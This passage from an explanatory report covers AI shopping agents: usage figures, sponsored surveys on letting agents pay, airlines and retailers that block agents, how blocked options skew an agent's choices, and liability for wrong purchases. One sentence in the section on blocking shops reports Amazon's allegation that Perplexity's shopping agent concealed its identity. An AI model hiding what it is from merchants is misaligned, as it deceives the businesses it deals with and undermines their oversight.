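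Mousicos (2026), in *Agentic AI*, cites web traffic data from HUMAN, a security company, in which Muse makes up an average of 72 percent of daily requests from AI agents, and 84 percent of requests go to product and search pages. The second figure doesn't show that people use agents more to look than to buy, because even an agent that always buys something may open dozens of product pages for each purchase.

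In December 2025, Visa reported that agents had made hundreds of purchases in controlled pilots and predicted that millions of people would use agents to complete purchases by the 2026 holiday season, according to Small Business Trends' *Visa Leads Push for AI-Powered Shopping as Secure Transactions Take Off*. The number of people who have installed Muse can't show whether the prediction was right, because people can install an agent without letting it pay.

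### What people say they would hand over

Companies with an interest in the answer have paid for most of the surveys on this question. Four of the surveys in the table are Visa's. The Paypers' *Visa B2AI report* describes the first, and Forestell (2026) presents part of the second in *Your AI Just Bought You a Couch. Are You Okay with That?* ITWeb's *Agentic commerce rises but trust remains key* covers the South African results, and Veja's *Agentes de IA naufragam em teste de compras autônomas promovido pela Visa* covers the Brazilian results. The fifth survey, which The Paypers' *Visa launches benchmark for AI shopping agents* mentions, comes from SEON, a company that sells fraud prevention software.

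| Sponsor | People asked | Reported use of AI | Willingness to let it buy or pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, with Morning Consult (January–February 2026) | 2,000 US consumers | Nearly 40% had bought something they wouldn't otherwise have considered | 38% comfortable with a purchase made autonomously |
| Visa (September 2026) | US consumers | 72% had used an AI assistant | 23% trusted AI to handle payments |
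| Visa, with Wakefield Research (2026) | South Africans, in a survey of 17 countries | 77% had used AI for shopping tasks | 23% would trust an agent at checkout |
| Visa (June 2026) | Brazilians | – | 67% very or extremely confident in letting agents buy |
| SEON (2026) | US adults | – | Half uncomfortable with agents using their card details |

In both the American and South African surveys, people were more willing to let AI do research than make payments. In the American survey, 58 percent were comfortable with AI comparing prices, and 60 percent would not let an agent spend any amount without approval. One of Visa's clients in South Africa uses AI to plan trips and compare flights and hotels, then books on the airline's and hotel's own websites to be sure the transaction is legitimate.

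The differences between countries are harder to interpret. Brazilians may trust agents more than Americans do, but one question was about being "confident" in letting an agent buy and the other was about trusting it to "handle payments". Someone who expected to approve the purchase before it went through could say yes to the first and no to the second. In a 2025 survey in the United States, Australia and New Zealand, Visa showed people a video of AI-assisted shopping before asking for their views. The video helped them understand the questions, but if it showed a purchase going well, it may also have made the idea more attractive.

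Survey answers may not predict behavior. Someone who says she would never let an agent spend without her approval may start approving purchases without reading them after twenty good ones, while someone who says she would allow it may hesitate when the agent asks for her card. A better study would offer a random half of an agent's users the option to approve purchases in advance, then record how many accept, what limits they set and how many later withdraw their approval. OpenAI could run such a study when it adds the planned limits.

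### Shops that turn agents away

Low usage is also poor evidence that people don't want these agents, because many companies don't let agents buy from them. Delta and United ban purchases by agents, according to Engadget. Amazon blocks Muse and has stopped Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's AI company, from placing orders. It has also sued the start-up Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent concealed its identity. Amazon cites privacy and security, but it would benefit if customers used its own shopping agents instead.

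Other companies give agents partial access. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that the television retailer QVC allows agents to complete purchases, while Tapestry, which owns the handbag brand Coach, sells through Google's AI tools but doesn't let agents use its own checkout. If a shopper picks a Walmart product inside Google's Gemini, Walmart's own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket, so the shopper finishes the purchase with an agent that works for the seller. TechCentral.ie's *Meta’s Muse will soon be able to complete purchases for users* reports that Shopify is opening its stores' checkouts to Muse.

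The blocks can make a good agent choose badly. Of the three Monday flights to Lisbon, the $482 one at 3 p.m. is best for a traveller who would pay $15 for each hour earlier she lands. If that airline bans agents, the best flight her agent can buy is the $560 one at noon. It costs $78 more and the earlier arrival is worth only $45 to her, so she is $33 worse off.

Blocked options can also distort the agent's model of the traveller. If she picks the noon flight from all three, she must value an hour at more than $26. If the only alternative was the $430 flight at 9 p.m., the same choice shows only that she values an hour at more than about $14.44. An agent that doesn't record which options were blocked will overestimate how much she cares about time and may overspend on her next trip.

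An agent could avoid both problems by separating searching from buying. If it can find the 3 p.m. flight but not pay for it, it should show her the flight and let her book it. If it can't search the airline's site, it should tell her which companies it left out. Many people already finish their purchases by hand. PYMNTS found that shoppers completed 59.7 percent of the most recent AI-assisted purchases on Amazon's website.

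### Who pays for a wrong purchase

If a product arrives broken, the buyer has much the same recourse when an agent was involved in the purchase. Cardholders who use ChatGPT Wallet keep their usual protection for eligible disputes, and the merchant still handles returns. In OpenAI's earlier checkout, the merchant and its payment provider were also responsible for refunds and disputed charges, according to OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*. Muse users who pay through Link, a service from the payments company Stripe, also get cover for lost or damaged items and free returns on eligible purchases, according to The Paypers' *Meta launches Muse AI agent with Stripe link checkout*.

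The harder case is a product that arrives as ordered but that the user never wanted. Realtid reports that Best Buy's terms treat a purchase by a digital agent as the customer's own. In TechCentral's *Visa lays groundwork for AI payments in South Africa*, Visa's head of risk for southern and eastern Africa similarly said that the consumer remains the originator of the payment, and that Visa decides fraud cases one by one under its existing rules. American Express, by contrast, promises to protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's error if they use specified agents.

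Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, told Fortune that the position might change when the customer's intent and the merchant's handling were both right but "something happened in the middle". Visa is changing the data it collects on each purchase to prevent such cases. A record of what the user asked for would help, because a merchant's record can show only what the agent ordered.

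The approval step creates a record that can help or hurt the user in a dispute. If the traveller approves a room for $170 and the agent books one for $210, the record supports her claim. If the agent confuses the dates and she approves a non-refundable room for the wrong night without noticing, the record shows that she agreed to it. The hotel has done nothing wrong, so she will probably have to pay unless her card covers agents' errors.
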